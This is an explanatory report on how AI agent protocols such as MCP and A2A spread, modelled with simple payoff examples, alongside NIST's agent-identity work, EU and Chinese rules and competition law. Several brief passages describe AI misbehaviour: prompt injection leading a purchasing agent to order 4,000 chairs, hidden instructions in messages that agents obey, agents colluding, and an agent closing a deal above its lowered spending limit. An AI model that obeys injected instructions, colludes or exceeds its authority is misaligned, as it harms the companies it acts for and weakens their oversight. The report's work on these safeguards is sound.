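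Suppose ten developers are considering a new protocol. Each adopter gains 1 for every other adopter and loses 4 to the work of building the protocol into its agents. If *n* others adopt, a developer has a net gain of *n* − 4 from adopting and 0 from staying out.

Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to adopt a standard, and adopting benefits a developer only if more than four others adopt it too. If all ten adopt, each gains 5 and would be worse off leaving. If nobody has adopted, a developer adopting alone would lose 4, so nobody starts. Both situations are stable, although every developer prefers universal adoption.

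A sponsor could start adoption by covering the early adopters' losses. If each developer assumes that nobody will follow it, the first adopter needs 4 units to break even, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The fifth breaks even without help, and the sixth gains. The sponsor would spend 10 units in total to start adoption worth 50. It could also pay nothing by persuading six developers to commit together, since each would then have five partners.

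This is a good reason to launch a protocol with partners already on board. Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 supporting organisations, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. Chan and colleagues warn that smaller and less well-known developers may struggle to compete even if their infrastructure has better features.

MCP depends less on outside partners than A2A does. A company with five AI applications and 20 tools could need 100 separate connections without a common standard. With MCP, it needs only 25 pieces of software, one for each application and tool. The company benefits even if none of its suppliers uses MCP, whereas a retailer that wants to order chairs over A2A gains nothing until a manufacturer adopts it too.

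### How MCP and A2A spread

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its rival OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google DeepMind followed soon after, according to a blog post by Avaya, which sells software for call centres. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP by December 2025. A company could then write one MCP server for its tool and reach the customers of all three.

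In the same month, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation fund that it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The donation changed who owned MCP more than who ran it, because the project's existing maintainers kept making the technical decisions.

Google gave up ownership of its protocol, A2A, much sooner. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) announced the transfer in June 2025, two months after the launch. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow formed the new project with Google. By then, more than 100 technology firms supported A2A, according to THE Journal's *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025).

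IBM had released a competing protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a month before A2A appeared. On 29 August 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced that the ACP team would wind down ACP's development and contribute to A2A instead. IBM's users got a migration guide and an adapter for their existing agents, and IBM got a seat on A2A's steering committee.

The ten-developer example shows why a merger can be worthwhile. If five developers use one protocol and five use another, each has four partners, which only just covers the cost of adopting. If one group switches, everybody has nine partners. The developers that switch each gain 5 units from their five new partners, so they still benefit even if switching costs them another 4. ACP was also only five months old, so IBM probably had few customers who depended on it.

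A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. Some earlier pages wrongly date the move sooner, including AI Central's *Protocols in Production*, which listed A2A under the Agentic AI Foundation in March 2026. The mistake is understandable, since the Linux Foundation hosts both A2A and the Agentic AI Foundation.

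### What the adoption figures count

Companies and foundations often cite large numbers as evidence of adoption, but they count different things. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), for instance, counts members, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts downloads of MCP's software libraries. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives the most detailed account of A2A in daily use.

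| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Agentic AI Foundation | Fewer than 40 in December 2025, over 250 in August 2026, 305 in October 2026 | Axios; Agentic AI Foundation |
| Organisations that say they support A2A | Over 50 in April 2025, over 100 in June 2025, over 150 in April 2026 | Linux Foundation; THE Journal |
| Prominent agents with documented support | 20 of 30 for MCP and 6 of 30 for A2A at the end of 2025 | The 2025 AI Agent Index |
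| Monthly downloads of MCP libraries | Over 97 million in December 2025, over 400 million in July 2026 | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| A2A in production | Named examples, such as Huawei's phone assistant, but no total | Agentic AI Foundation |

Membership can be expensive. The eight founding members at the highest level paid $350,000, according to the software developer Willison (2025). Members don't have to run agents, and recent ones include the Gates Foundation and the US standards agency NIST.

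Stating support for a standard takes little effort. A2A's count of supporters was "over 150" in both April and August 2026, while the Agentic AI Foundation kept gaining members. A2A's growth may have slowed, or nobody may have updated the number.

Downloads are closer to actual use, but one company's automated systems may download the same library thousands of times. The dates given for download counts also conflict. Anthropic reported 97 million monthly downloads in December 2025, but *MCP is Growing Up*, a set of slides by Jones from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the same figure for March 2026. If both are right, downloads stayed flat all winter and then quadrupled by July. It seems more likely that the slides repeated an old number.

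Huawei provides better evidence of production use. It has made A2A the standard link between its assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps on its operating system, HarmonyOS. WeChat is among the first major apps to connect with phone assistants this way, so users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a video call. The Linux Foundation also reports production use in supply chains, insurance and finance, but doesn't say how many companies are involved or how often their agents deal with outsiders.

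People who install these systems describe a slower start. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data says the firm uses MCP heavily but A2A much less, because its clients automate one process at a time. A manager at the software company Digital.ai adds that large companies are still at a very early stage. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the large gap between MCP and A2A in the AI Agent Index.

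### Who gains from connectivity and who gains from transparency

Identity standards have spread more slowly. Only one of the 30 agents in the Index signed its web requests, and A2A still lets each developer decide whether to sign its Agent Cards. The Digital.ai manager told TechTarget that nobody has figured out how to give an agent an identity that works across vendors. In October 2026, the head of the Agentic AI Foundation said its members were asking how agents authenticate, how to verify their actions and who is accountable for them.

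Support for commitment standards is also hard to interpret. AP2 had more than 60 supporters at its launch, and the Linux Foundation gave the same figure in April 2026, but AP2 proves only consent to a purchase and leaves enforcement to others.

One explanation is that developers keep most of the gains from connectivity, while much of the benefit of transparency goes to others. Suppose certifying a sales agent costs its developer 3 units. The certificate brings the developer 1 unit in extra sales and saves customers 5 units in checks and bad deals. The total benefit is 6 units, twice the cost, but the developer loses 2. It will seek certification only if customers pass on at least 2 of their 5 units, perhaps by paying higher prices or buying only from certified agents.

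If this explanation is right, transparency should spread faster where the developer or its paying customers benefit directly. There are some signs of this. The July 2026 revision of MCP made it easier to connect to the login systems that companies already use, and administrators can now approve a Claude connector once for their whole company. These changes help Anthropic sell to large customers but do much less for an outside manufacturer that wants to know who is responsible for a purchasing agent.

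Chan and colleagues expect demand for identity checks from platforms that lose money without them. In one case, a man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Chan and colleagues also expect more demand for certification in government and health care, where software already often has to meet quality standards.

Whether developers adopt a standard depends partly on how much they gain from it and partly on how many others have to act before they gain anything. A2A and MCP are both connectivity standards, but A2A trails MCP because the companies that adopt it benefit only once their counterparties have adopted it too. Agent IDs are weak on both factors, because they mainly help other parties and work only if those parties recognise them.

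Adoption of identity and commitment standards may also be slow because few companies need them yet. Commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, and most companies still seem to use agents for simpler jobs. If low demand is the main reason, adoption should catch up as agents from different companies trade more, but if the main reason is that others get the benefits, it will still lag. Companies' agents don't yet trade with each other enough to tell which reason matters more.

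Companies can also resist measures other than transparency when the benefits go to others. Customers would like a way to undo an agent's mistaken order, but merchants may resist because it would make their sales unpredictable. Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI companies might hesitate to let users limit how their agents view advertisements or make purchases if the companies earn money from those activities.

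### Upgrades and incompatible versions

Developers have to keep spending money on a protocol after they adopt it. Anthropic calls the July 2026 revision of MCP one of the most significant so far, and developers who want its new features have to update and test their software. If upgrades come without much warning, small companies may put them off, and their agents may then be unable to work with those of companies that have upgraded.

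MCP's maintainers have responded by fixing a schedule. The Model Context Protocol Blog announced in November 2026 that new versions would normally appear twice a year, in March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. The preparations for each one follow a timetable:

| Time before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 months | Planning begins |
| 6 months | Maintainers begin reviewing proposals |
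| 2½ months | New features close; only fixes and clarifications can follow |
| 1½ months | Test versions of the main software libraries appear |
| 1 month | Only critical security fixes and serious defects justify a change |

A proposal that isn't ready moves to the next version. The retailer's engineers can therefore budget for an upgrade and test it before their suppliers switch. Each upgrade still costs as much, and two releases a year may be too many for a small workshop.

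Conformance tests can catch software that claims to follow a standard but doesn't fully comply. Many developers have copied the message format of OpenAI's chat service, for example, and Willison counts dozens of slightly incompatible versions. He would like a written specification with a test suite. MCP already has such tests for its libraries, and its Ruby library passed all of them before its 1.0 release, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog. A2A's roadmap also includes broader testing.

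### Secrets, liability and privacy

Companies can use A2A without showing each other how their agents work. A transparency standard may involve disclosing more, such as an agent's tools, test results or instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could also show how capable an agent is. Strong agents may find it easier to trick weak ones, so a user might prefer to deal only with agents no stronger than their own. But a company with a weak agent would have good reason not to disclose its capability, since the certificate could attract attackers.

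An auditor can reduce this conflict by inspecting the agent in confidence and publishing only whether it passed. A large buyer could require such an audit in its contracts. For this to work, the auditor also has to be independent, which TRUSTe was not, because it took fees from the websites it certified.

Records create a different problem, because they can help a company's opponents in a dispute. Suppose a detailed log saves the manufacturer 2 units when it did nothing wrong and costs it 5 when it did. If the manufacturer is at fault in a share *f* of its disputes, the log is worth

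2(1 − *f*) − 5*f* = 2 − 7*f*

per dispute on average. Keeping logs pays only if *f* is below 2/7, or about 29%. A careful manufacturer would keep them willingly, while a careless one would prefer not to. Customers could therefore treat missing logs as a warning, and large customers could refuse to deal without them.

Incident reports carry a similar risk. They help developers fix faults, but they can also give a company a reputation for unsafe agents. Chan and colleagues point to confidential reporting in aviation, which lets the whole industry learn from mistakes without publicly naming the company responsible. But customers don't learn who made the mistake either. Insurance may help, because an insurer could base premiums on records of how often people had to overrule an agent. This would reward careful developers without making the records public.

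Users also have reasons to resist standards that link an agent to a legal identity. Such standards require collecting personal information, and less anonymity can discourage whistleblowers or expose people to harassment. An intermediary could instead confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing who that person is. Large platforms could do this easily, since many people already use a Google account to log in to other companies' websites. But a platform that verified everybody's agents could also learn which services those agents use, so users might trust a neutral organisation more.

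### Why a leading firm may prefer a closed system

Chan and colleagues warn that a leading agent developer could protect its position by ignoring IDs that competitors issue or by refusing to let agents take their reputations elsewhere, much as a restaurant can't move its reviews from Yelp to Google.

Suppose six of the ten developers belong to a leading firm's closed network and the other four share a smaller one. A developer in the smaller network has three partners, but would have six if it moved to the leader's. If the two networks connected, every developer would have nine. That would give each of the leader's six developers four more partners, but it would remove the main reason for the others to join. If the leader can charge them for joining, it may earn more by staying closed, even though this leaves every developer with fewer partners.

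This makes it slightly surprising that Anthropic and Google opened their protocols. The most likely reason is that neither could have kept its customers inside a closed network. A Google executive told Axios that A2A began from the assumption that customers use agents from several providers. If one company's agents came to dominate the market, that company would have less reason to stay open.

Neutral governance is the usual private remedy. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A's supporters, many of which compete directly, would not stay together if one of them controlled the protocol. The foundation depends on members, so it has an interest in arguing this, but the history gives it some support. IBM abandoned its own protocol two months after Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, and might have been more reluctant to do so if a competitor had still owned A2A.

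A foundation controls the specification but not its members' products, so a company can sit on the steering committee and still prevent its customers from taking their reputations to another marketplace. Neutral governance doesn't necessarily protect a small manufacturer either, since the committee's other members were also large technology companies when Blair and Segal announced IBM's seat. Large buyers may have more influence because they can refuse to buy an agent whose records they can't take with them.

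### Agents that no developer controls

Most of these remedies depend on someone running the agent as a service who can be held to a contract. But anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights), modify it, and run an agent on their own computer. Audits of developers and cloud companies would miss such agents, and no intermediary can monitor what they do.

The parties that deal with locally run agents still have some influence. The separate channels that Chan and colleagues propose could attract agents by offering simpler instructions and higher request limits, and a website could require an ID in return. The owner of a locally run agent might accept this to get faster service, even though no developer could force them to use an ID.

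For developers to adopt a channel built for agents, it has to be better than using the ordinary website. Agents have often struggled with pages designed for people, which makes a simpler channel attractive, but they are likely to need it less as they improve. Chan and colleagues therefore think it may be urgent to introduce these channels. Criminals may avoid them even if they are convenient, and websites cannot reliably recognise every agent that pretends to be a person.

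Reports from counterparties can fill part of the gap. If a locally run agent cheats a manufacturer, the manufacturer can report the agent even though the model's developer never saw the deal. But a report about an anonymous agent may not result in any action, which gives companies another reason to prefer agents with an ID.

### How the internet got locked in to unverified routes

A standard that spreads quickly can be hard to fix later. The internet's separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. BGP lets any network announce a route to any other and provides no way to verify it. In 2008, an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube for its own customers and accidentally sent the false route abroad. Other networks accepted it and misdirected YouTube's traffic, and the site went down worldwide.

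Engineers have since developed ways to verify routes, but Chan and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, noted in 2025 that adoption has been slow. Networks have used signed records of who may announce a block of addresses far more than BGPsec, which signs each step of a route. Signed records could have exposed the false YouTube route if enough networks had checked them, but they can't catch a network that names the right owner and lies about the path.

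The ten-developer example shows how developers can all stay with a worse protocol. Suppose all ten use an old protocol and each earns 9, or 1 from each of its nine partners. A safer protocol would be worth 1.5 per partner and cost each developer 4 to build. If all ten switched, each would earn 9.5. But a developer that switched alone would have no partners and would lose 4. A developer gains by switching only if at least six of the other nine also switch.

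A developer can reduce the risk by supporting both protocols, because it then keeps all its old partners and risks only the 4 units needed to add the new one. But it gains only 0.5 units for each partner that also adds the new protocol, so it benefits overall only if all nine do. Similarly, in routing, a network that signs its records gets little protection until others check them, and checking catches few mistakes until others sign.

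Signed Agent Cards could also remain rare. As long as most cards are unsigned, a purchasing agent that rejected unsigned cards would lose most of its possible suppliers. Manufacturers have little reason to sign cards that nobody checks. Every new company that publishes an unsigned card makes it harder to start requiring signatures.

A large buyer or platform can break the deadlock by setting a date after which it accepts only signed cards. If selling to that buyer is worth 5 units to each developer and signing costs 4, a developer gains by signing even if no others do. Huawei has this kind of influence over HarmonyOS app developers, who must support A2A if they want Celia to pass tasks to their agents. A platform could also use this influence to demand terms that mainly benefit itself. A requirement would be harder to abuse if it came from a neutral specification and gave small suppliers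 enough time to prepare.

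## What governments and standards bodies can do about adoption

A large buyer can pressure its suppliers to sign their Agent Cards by refusing unsigned ones. A government can put the same pressure on a whole market, and has several ways to do so before resorting to a law that applies to everyone.

### From voluntary standard to legal duty

| Route | Example | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|
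| Voluntary standard | NIST's guidelines on AI agents | Ignore it |
| Procurement condition | US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products tested against NIST's FIPS 140 standard | Ignore it and lose those customers |
| Presumption of compliance | Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system that follows an official European standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers | Meet the requirements in another way and prove it |
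| Mandate | Since December 2024, new phones sold in the EU have needed a USB-C charging port | Leave the market |

Each route changes what a developer gains by adopting. In the earlier example, certifying a sales agent cost its developer 3 units and brought in 1, for a loss of 2. A government contract worth more than 2 units would make certifying worthwhile, and so would a presumption that saved more than 2 units of legal work. The effect of a mandate depends on enforcement. If the fine is 10 units but regulators catch only 15% of offenders, the expected penalty is 1.5 units. That is less than the 2 units lost by certifying, so the developer still does better without the certificate.

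A presumption of compliance also requires a finished standard. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST has chosen the voluntary route. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on agents, which NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides into three lines of work. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) gives more detail on each:

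- For industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works to keep the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies.
- For open protocols, NIST tries to identify and reduce barriers to interoperability. The National Science Foundation, which funds US research, pays for the development and security of open-source projects.
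- For research, NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that protocol designers and customers can use.

The most concrete work so far concerns identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to link that action to a person's approval, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

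The plan is to apply existing standards to agents and publish working examples. Booth and colleagues list MCP and five other standards, including OAuth, which lets one program grant another limited access, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems. They don't list A2A, which fits the paper's scope, since the project will begin with agents inside a company, where the company can see and control them. The project may address external agents from untrusted sources later, so its first phase doesn't cover the manufacturer that receives an order from an unfamiliar purchasing agent.

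| Date in 2026 | What NIST published on agent identity |
|---|---|
| 5 February | The concept paper, open for comment until 2 April |
| 27 August | A post on weak identity practices that the comments had described |
| 27 October | Ten design principles |
| By mid-November | A summary of the comments and an online collection of resources |

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In the August post, NIST warned that most of the problems were decades old and that companies rushing to install agents were returning to outdated security practices.

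The October principles, published in Booth's (2026) post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, cover both consumers' and companies' agents. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to revoke, people should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

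The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. As in AP2, a program outside the language model could check every order. It would reject an order for 4,000 chairs that exceeded the agent's limit, even if a prompt injection had caused the retailer's agent to place it.

NIST acknowledges that existing technology does not yet satisfy all ten principles. Its final product will be a practice guide with designs that engineers have built and tested in its laboratory. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

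Nine months of work had therefore produced principles and resources, but no new standard for agents. This was fast for standards work but slower than the protocols, since A2A and MCP both made incompatible changes in the same period. NIST has also published a playbook on rogue agents, which Parnes (2026) criticises in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving victims exposed.

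### What the formal standards bodies offer

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does the same for the web. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, publish joint standards on AI. The agent-related work of these four bodies is at very different stages.

| Body | Work | Stage |
|---|---|---|
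| IETF | OAuth 2.1, the rules for granting access that MCP follows | Still a draft in February 2026 |
| IETF | Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites | Working group formed in 2025 |
| W3C | Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | Finished standards |
| W3C | Protocols for AI agents | A community group, whose reports are not W3C standards |
| ISO/IEC | 42001 on managing AI in an organisation and 23894 on AI risk | Published in 2023 |

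The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes technical recommendations, which bind companies only if a country writes them into its law.

Companies may adopt a standard before its text is final, as MCP's use of a draft shows. A finished standard may still not solve the retailer's problem. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a manufacturer could be certified under it and still run a sales agent that misreads dates.

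The W3C's identity standards come closer. A decentralised identifier lets its owner prove control of it without relying on a central registry, and a verifiable credential is a certificate in a standard format. But the sales agent still has to trust whoever signed the credential.

No widely trusted body issues certificates for AI agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to one that websites faced before Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, made certificates for encrypted connections nearly universal. An equivalent for agents would need money and enough standing for rival companies to accept its certificates. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed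 to organise one, and report that none has taken this on.

Such an issuer would also need a way to withdraw credentials. It can't reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central service that stays connected to everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems avoid this problem by using credentials that expire quickly, but an agent that runs for months must then keep renewing them.

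### EU and Chinese rules

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, but not on ordinary purchasing, such as buying office chairs. It places a lighter duty on a wider range of systems. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Under the Act, the manufacturer's sales agent must make clear that it is an AI system if it writes to a human buyer at the retailer. This duty is owed to people, so it does little for the retailer's AI purchasing agent. The Act does not set a common message format, require a general agent ID or oblige one company's agent to recognise another's credentials.

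Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must give technical information to companies that build products on their models. This would help the software vendor behind a purchasing agent but not the manufacturer that receives the agent's orders. For the most advanced models, developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

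The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing cooperation. When looking for systemic risks, its signatories should consider tendencies such as collusion between AI systems and failures to coordinate. This could encourage developers to test how their models behave together. But the tests concern large-scale risks from a model, and developers don't have to share the results with a company deciding whether to accept an order from an agent.

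China distinguishes mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB, from recommended ones, which begin with GB/T. One mandatory standard, in force since September 2025, specifies how services must label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. These labels can help people recognise a generated picture, but the standard doesn't cover how agents trade with each other.

At least some Chinese systems for messaging between agents are compatible with those used elsewhere. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A, and the Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project started by Chinese developers, builds its identities on the W3C's decentralised identifiers. However, shared formats don't guarantee trust. A German manufacturer might be able to read an order from a Chinese purchasing agent but not accept the organisation that certified the agent.

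Governments could agree to recognize each other's certificates, as they do for some other products. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the OECD-led Hiroshima process as starting points for international agreements, although both would need new principles for systems of interacting agents.

### Messaging under the Digital Markets Act

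The EU has already tried to force dominant networks to connect with their rivals. Under Article 7 of its Digital Markets Act, a messaging service designated as a gatekeeper by the European Commission must let other services connect on request and free of charge. The Commission designated Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023 and later decided not to designate Apple's iMessage.

The law phased in the required functions, starting with messages and files between two users. Group chats followed two years after designation, and voice and video calls after four. Meta had to publish its technical terms and preserve the level of security its own users had, including end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

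Meta published terms for WhatsApp in March 2024. It asked other services to use the Signal protocol, the encryption method WhatsApp already used, unless they could show that another method was equally secure. In November 2025, more than two years after the designation, Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket.

Signal and Threema, two of the best-known private messengers, declined to connect, saying they could not maintain their privacy standards if they did. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two apps, but neither service can control what the other app does with the message after it arrives. Each service would also have to rely on the other to identify its users. Meta raised a similar concern about messages that leave WhatsApp.

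The mandate got Meta to build a connection that it had little commercial reason to build, but it did much less to make other services want one. Article 7 binds only the gatekeeper, so a small service must still decide whether the extra contacts are worth the engineering work and the risk to its reputation. Many of its users can install WhatsApp as well, which makes the connection less valuable.

Such a mandate might work better for business agents than for messaging apps. In the ten-developer example, six developers belonged to a leader's closed network and four to a smaller one. If the leader had to open its network, each of the four could gain six partners. At 1 unit per partner and a cost of 4 to build the connection, each would have a net gain of 2. A manufacturer that can't join the closed network at all would gain even more. Messaging users have less to gain because they can usually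 install a second app for free.

The security problem could be worse for agents than for people, because a message to an agent can contain hidden instructions that the agent obeys, as well as lies. A law that required a platform to accept every outside agent would make such attacks easier. The law would need to let the platform refuse agents for specific, published reasons, and someone would have to check that the platform wasn't using security as an excuse to exclude its rivals.

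### When rivals agree on a standard

Developers who set a standard together are often competitors, so competition law limits what they can agree on. US and EU law prohibit agreements that fix prices or unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to write dates as year, month and day is very unlikely to raise a legal problem. An agreement on how agents divide the gains from a deal comes closer to fixing commercial terms, and a clause that told competing sales agents never to undercut each other would plainly create a cartel.

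An agreement to exclude others is also risky. If the largest developers agreed that their agents would reject any agent without a particular certificate, a small company that could not afford the certificate might complain of a boycott.

Open procedures reduce these risks. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standards agreement normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can access it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Meeting these conditions doesn't protect a price-fixing agreement written as a standard.

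Even when a standards process is formally open, one side can control the outcome by recruiting enough voters. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the steel makers had not broken its rules, but the Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the manufacturers, immunity from antitrust liability.

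Standards bodies could guard against this by limiting the votes of any one company or industry, and by requiring technical reasons for leaving out a rival's design. Small manufacturers and customers may also need help with the cost of taking part, since they may not have an engineer to spare even when meetings are open to everyone.

Voluntary adoption is fine for message formats, which companies have their own reasons to follow, but some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them. Reid and colleagues observe that monitoring for collusion must be compulsory, because the companies whose agents collude profit from it. A marketplace can require monitoring in its terms for participants. Across a whole industry, a public authority is better placed to impose the requirement than a group of competitors.

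Rival developers could warn each other of faults by sharing incident reports, but sales agents' logs may also contain recent prices. A neutral body could collect the logs and pass on only what others need to fix the faults.

### The memo and the Australian report

Two documents from 2026 address what governments might do about interacting agents. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in September, proposes five areas for action. It is based on a workshop the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation. The Australian report, published in August, identifies who can use each safeguard and where nobody can, but makes no policy recommendations.

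Reid and colleagues sort agents by how much common governance they can rely on. A company that runs all the agents can set the rules and inspect everything. Companies that join a marketplace or sign an agreement share rules but can't inspect each other's systems. In an open environment, agents deal with unfamiliar agents, and no common authority governs them. The chair order could fall into either of the last two groups, depending on whether it goes through a marketplace or directly over A2A.

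In one example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000. It then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A marketplace could prevent this by making agents confirm their authority just before they commit, or limit the damage with a cooling-off period. If the two companies deal directly, each can check its own agent, but neither can impose a cooling-off period on the other.

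The memo's proposals look easier to carry out in a marketplace than in an open environment:

| What the memo proposes | What a marketplace can do, according to Reid and colleagues | What is missing in open environments |
|---|---|---|
| Identify: standard agent IDs and registries of models | Link every agent to a company that others can check | A widely trusted issuer |
| Evaluate: tests of how agents behave with other systems | Require participants to test their agents together | Advance knowledge of whom an agent will meet |
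| Monitor: continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Watch for unusual patterns and pause trading | Anyone who can stop a failure across several platforms |
| Report: ways to report incidents before they spread | Require participants to share reports | Anyone who can require it of all companies |
| Incentivise: liability, insurance and procurement rules | Set standards of conduct and procedures for disputes | Settled law on who is responsible when many agents contribute to a harm |

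The two documents agree on most of the safeguards. The memo goes further on incentives, which Reid and colleagues mostly leave to lawyers and regulators. For example, liability could give developers a reason to pay for transparency that mainly benefits others, because developers would bear part of the cost when their agents cause harm.

The Australian report is more useful for deciding where a government should act. A marketplace operator already has the power and a commercial reason to set rules for its traders, but no company has that power over strangers on the open internet. Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms would require several operators to act at once, and it is unclear who would be legally liable for lost business if they halted trading by mistake.

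Efforts to assign the work are still at an early stage. The workshop brought together 40 experts, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, set out to discuss which organisations should carry out each of the five actions.

### Mandate early or wait?

The best argument for acting early is that shared infrastructure gets harder to change as more companies rely on it. Internet routing shows how long such infrastructure can go without a needed security check. Reid and colleagues expect identity systems, emergency stops and monitoring across many agents to be cheaper to build now, and perhaps impossible to add once large numbers of agents are running.

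Agents may also set conventions themselves. In the AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents have run for over a year with lasting memory, the agents built a public page through which outside agents could contact them. They also wrote files to help other agents discover them, joined public registries, and changed their conventions when something didn't work. If many agents do this, a later standard will have to replace the conventions they already use.

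The case for waiting is that early designs are often wrong. A law written in 2025 might have required MCP's sessions, which the project removed a year later, or A2A's old message format. Plausible ideas can also backfire, as richer reputation records did in CoopEval and publishing prices for concrete did in Denmark. The Danish authorities kept publishing them for more than two years after prices began to rise.

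Whether a government should mandate a standard early depends partly on how likely the design is to be wrong. Suppose a company would pay 2 units to build a standard into its agents now, or 5 later, when it has more agents to change. If the government mandates a design today, the company pays 2 now and, if the design turns out to be wrong, another 5 to replace it. If the probability of that is *w*, the expected cost is 2 + 5*w*, compared with 5 for waiting, so acting early is cheaper if *w* is below 60%.

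That threshold would be higher if agents caused serious harm while the government waited, and lower if the wrong design also caused harm. Whether to require a standard early can therefore depend on the standard. Linking a commercial agent to a company responsible for it has a clear purpose, and the methods are fairly mature, so an early requirement looks reasonable for large purchases. The evidence is much too thin to justify mandating a particular reputation system or a rule for dividing gains.

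A law can also require a result and leave the method open. For example, it might require that a seller be able to find out which company is responsible for any order above €10,000. Standards bodies could then choose the format of the credential and update it without a new law. Several incompatible methods might satisfy the law, so regulators would still have to make sure that companies accept each other's credentials.

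Governments can test a requirement in their own purchasing before making it law. A ministry that buys thousands of chairs a year could accept only suppliers whose sales agents provide signed Agent Cards and keep a record of their promises. It could count how many small suppliers drop out and check whether the records help to settle disputes about late deliveries. If the requirement did more harm than good, the ministry could leave it out of the next contract without asking a parliament to repeal a law.
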